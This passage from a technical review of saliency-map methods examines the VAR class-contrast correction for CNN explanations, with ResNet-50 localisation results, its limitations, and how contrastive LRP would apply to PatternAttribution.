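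Measurements of the two factors support this. In *Now you see me! A framework for obtaining class-relevant saliency maps*, Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025) measured the share of each ResNet-50 map that fell in the correct quarter of a grid of four ImageNet photographs. A map that ignored the class would average 0.25. Guided Backpropagation scored 0.35, Grad-CAM 0.72 and their product 0.75.

Guided Grad-CAM also has Grad-CAM's weaknesses. Grad-CAM often fails to distinguish between a network's top two predicted classes, which may be why Guided Grad-CAM did badly in Iwana and colleagues' second-class test. *CASE* tries to fix the Grad-CAM part by building the comparison between classes into the coarse map. It notes that contrastive LRP can't do this, because that method works only with LRP's relevance.

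### Comparing classes at every pixel

Walter and colleagues propose a correction that works on finished maps from many existing methods. They call it VAR, for "Visualizing Actually Relevant features". It has three steps:

1. Choose a set $K$ of classes and make a map $H_c$ for each.
2. At each pixel, apply the softmax function across the classes. This turns the maps' values into weights $M_c$ that add up to 1.
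3. Multiply each map by its weights, and delete every pixel whose weight doesn't exceed an equal share, $1/|K|$, by more than 0.01.

The weights are

$$M_c(i,j) = \frac{e^{H_c(i,j)/t}}{\sum_{k \in K} e^{H_k(i,j)/t}}, \qquad t = 0.1$$

The low value of $t$ exaggerates small differences. In an earlier example, the "zebra" map was 103 on the zebra and 100 on the elephant, and the "elephant" map was the reverse. Scaled to a maximum of 1, the zebra map is 1 on the zebra and 0.97 on the elephant. Its weight is then 0.57 on the zebra and 0.43 on the elephant. Only pixels with a weight above one half stay, so a 3% difference between the maps is enough to keep the zebra and remove the elephant entirely.

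Walter and colleagues say that their method can keep evidence shared by related classes, which subtraction removes. Whether it does depends on which classes are in the set $K$. Suppose a cougar's ears are equally bright in the maps for "cougar" and "lynx". If $K$ contains only those two classes, each gets a weight of exactly one half at the ears, which is the equal share, so the ears vanish from both maps. Adding two unrelated classes with faint values there lowers the equal share to a quarter, while the weights for "cougar" and "lynx" stay near one half, so the ears remain.

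They tested five methods on ResNet-50, using 12,500 grids of four ImageNet photographs and the ordinary photographs of MS-COCO, a dataset with outlined objects. The scores are the share of each map that falls on the target region:

| Method on ResNet-50 | Grid, original | Grid, corrected | COCO, original | COCO, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
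| Grad-CAM | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Gradient times input | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

Guided Backpropagation gains the most on the grids. The fraction of its marked area that lies in the correct quarter (precision) rises from 0.25 to 0.83, but the fraction of that quarter the map covers falls from 0.47 to 0.33.

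Gu and Tresp had recovered class differences from Guided Backpropagation by subtraction, but they hadn't ruled out that the differences were noise. Noise would favour each quarter equally often, so exaggerating it would leave the score near 0.25. Because the score rose to 0.89, the small differences between Guided Backpropagation's maps must mostly favour the right photograph.

A few pictures suggest that the corrected maps also find pixels that matter to the score of the class being explained. In one, ResNet-50 gives "zebra" a probability of 1.00. Removing the pixels that plain Guided Backpropagation marks for "bison" lowers this to 0.00. With the correction, removing the "bison" pixels only lowers it to 0.97, while removing the "zebra" pixels still lowers it to 0.01.

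The same happened with an image of a cougar. Removing the pixels marked for "lynx" lowered the "cougar" score from 0.99 to 0.00 without the correction, but only to 0.88 with it.

The main objection is that the researchers tell the method which classes to compare. On the grids, $K$ contains exactly the four classes in the picture, and on COCO it contains the target classes. Someone with an ordinary photograph wouldn't have this list. Walter and colleagues suggest using the network's most probable classes plus its least probable one, or just the single most and least probable classes, but their localisation scores don't measure how well either choice works. The much smaller gains on COCO suggest that the correction helps less outside artificial grids.

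The correction can also remove too much. In a test that starts from a blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, it changed the ResNet-50 scores by only 0.01 or 0.02. On ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, it lowered one of Guided Grad-CAM's scores from 0.81 to 0.53. Walter and colleagues attribute such losses to maps that mark only distinctive parts, such as the handle of a cup, while the test gives higher scores to maps that mark the whole cup.

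Randomising the network's weights changed the corrected maps more than the uncorrected ones, which counts as an improvement in that test. But a step that exaggerates small differences would make almost any map change more, so this result adds little evidence beyond the grid results.

The March 2025 experiments didn't include LRP, and the correction could work poorly with the z+-rule. With two classes, it keeps a pixel only if the pixel's values in the two scaled maps differ by more than about 0.004. Sixt and colleagues compared z+-rule maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" that differed by about 0.0004, if their figure is an average over the pixels. With a difference that small, the correction would delete most of both maps.

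Walter and colleagues have since retitled the paper *Hidden in Plain Sight*. The February 2026 version reports up to twofold improvements across 18 methods and 7 types of network. It identifies the use of logits as a main cause of unspecific maps, because a logit contains no information about the competing classes. Simonyan and colleagues had preferred logits for the same reason.

### What could work for PatternAttribution

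PatternAttribution has had much less attention. Kohlbrenner and colleagues compared it with LRP, but only in its uncorrected form. Gu and colleagues, Iwana and colleagues, and Walter and colleagues (in their March 2025 paper) didn't apply their corrections to it.

Version 1 of contrastive LRP should carry over easily to PatternAttribution, because PatternAttribution also preserves the total from layer to layer. On the toy network, this version would subtract (0, 3) from (3, 0) and leave the correct map for $A$ unchanged.

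Version 2 would fail with PatternAttribution, because reversing the signs of a neuron's weights also reverses its output and the linear pattern fitted to that output. PatternAttribution multiplies the weights by the pattern, so the signs cancel. For $A$, the weights (2, −1) and the pattern (2/3, 1/3) give (4/3, −1/3), and so do (−2, 1) and (−2/3, −1/3). The "opposite" map is therefore identical to the original, and subtracting it gives zero everywhere. The z-rule has the same problem, since reversing all the weights leaves each input's share of the total unchanged.
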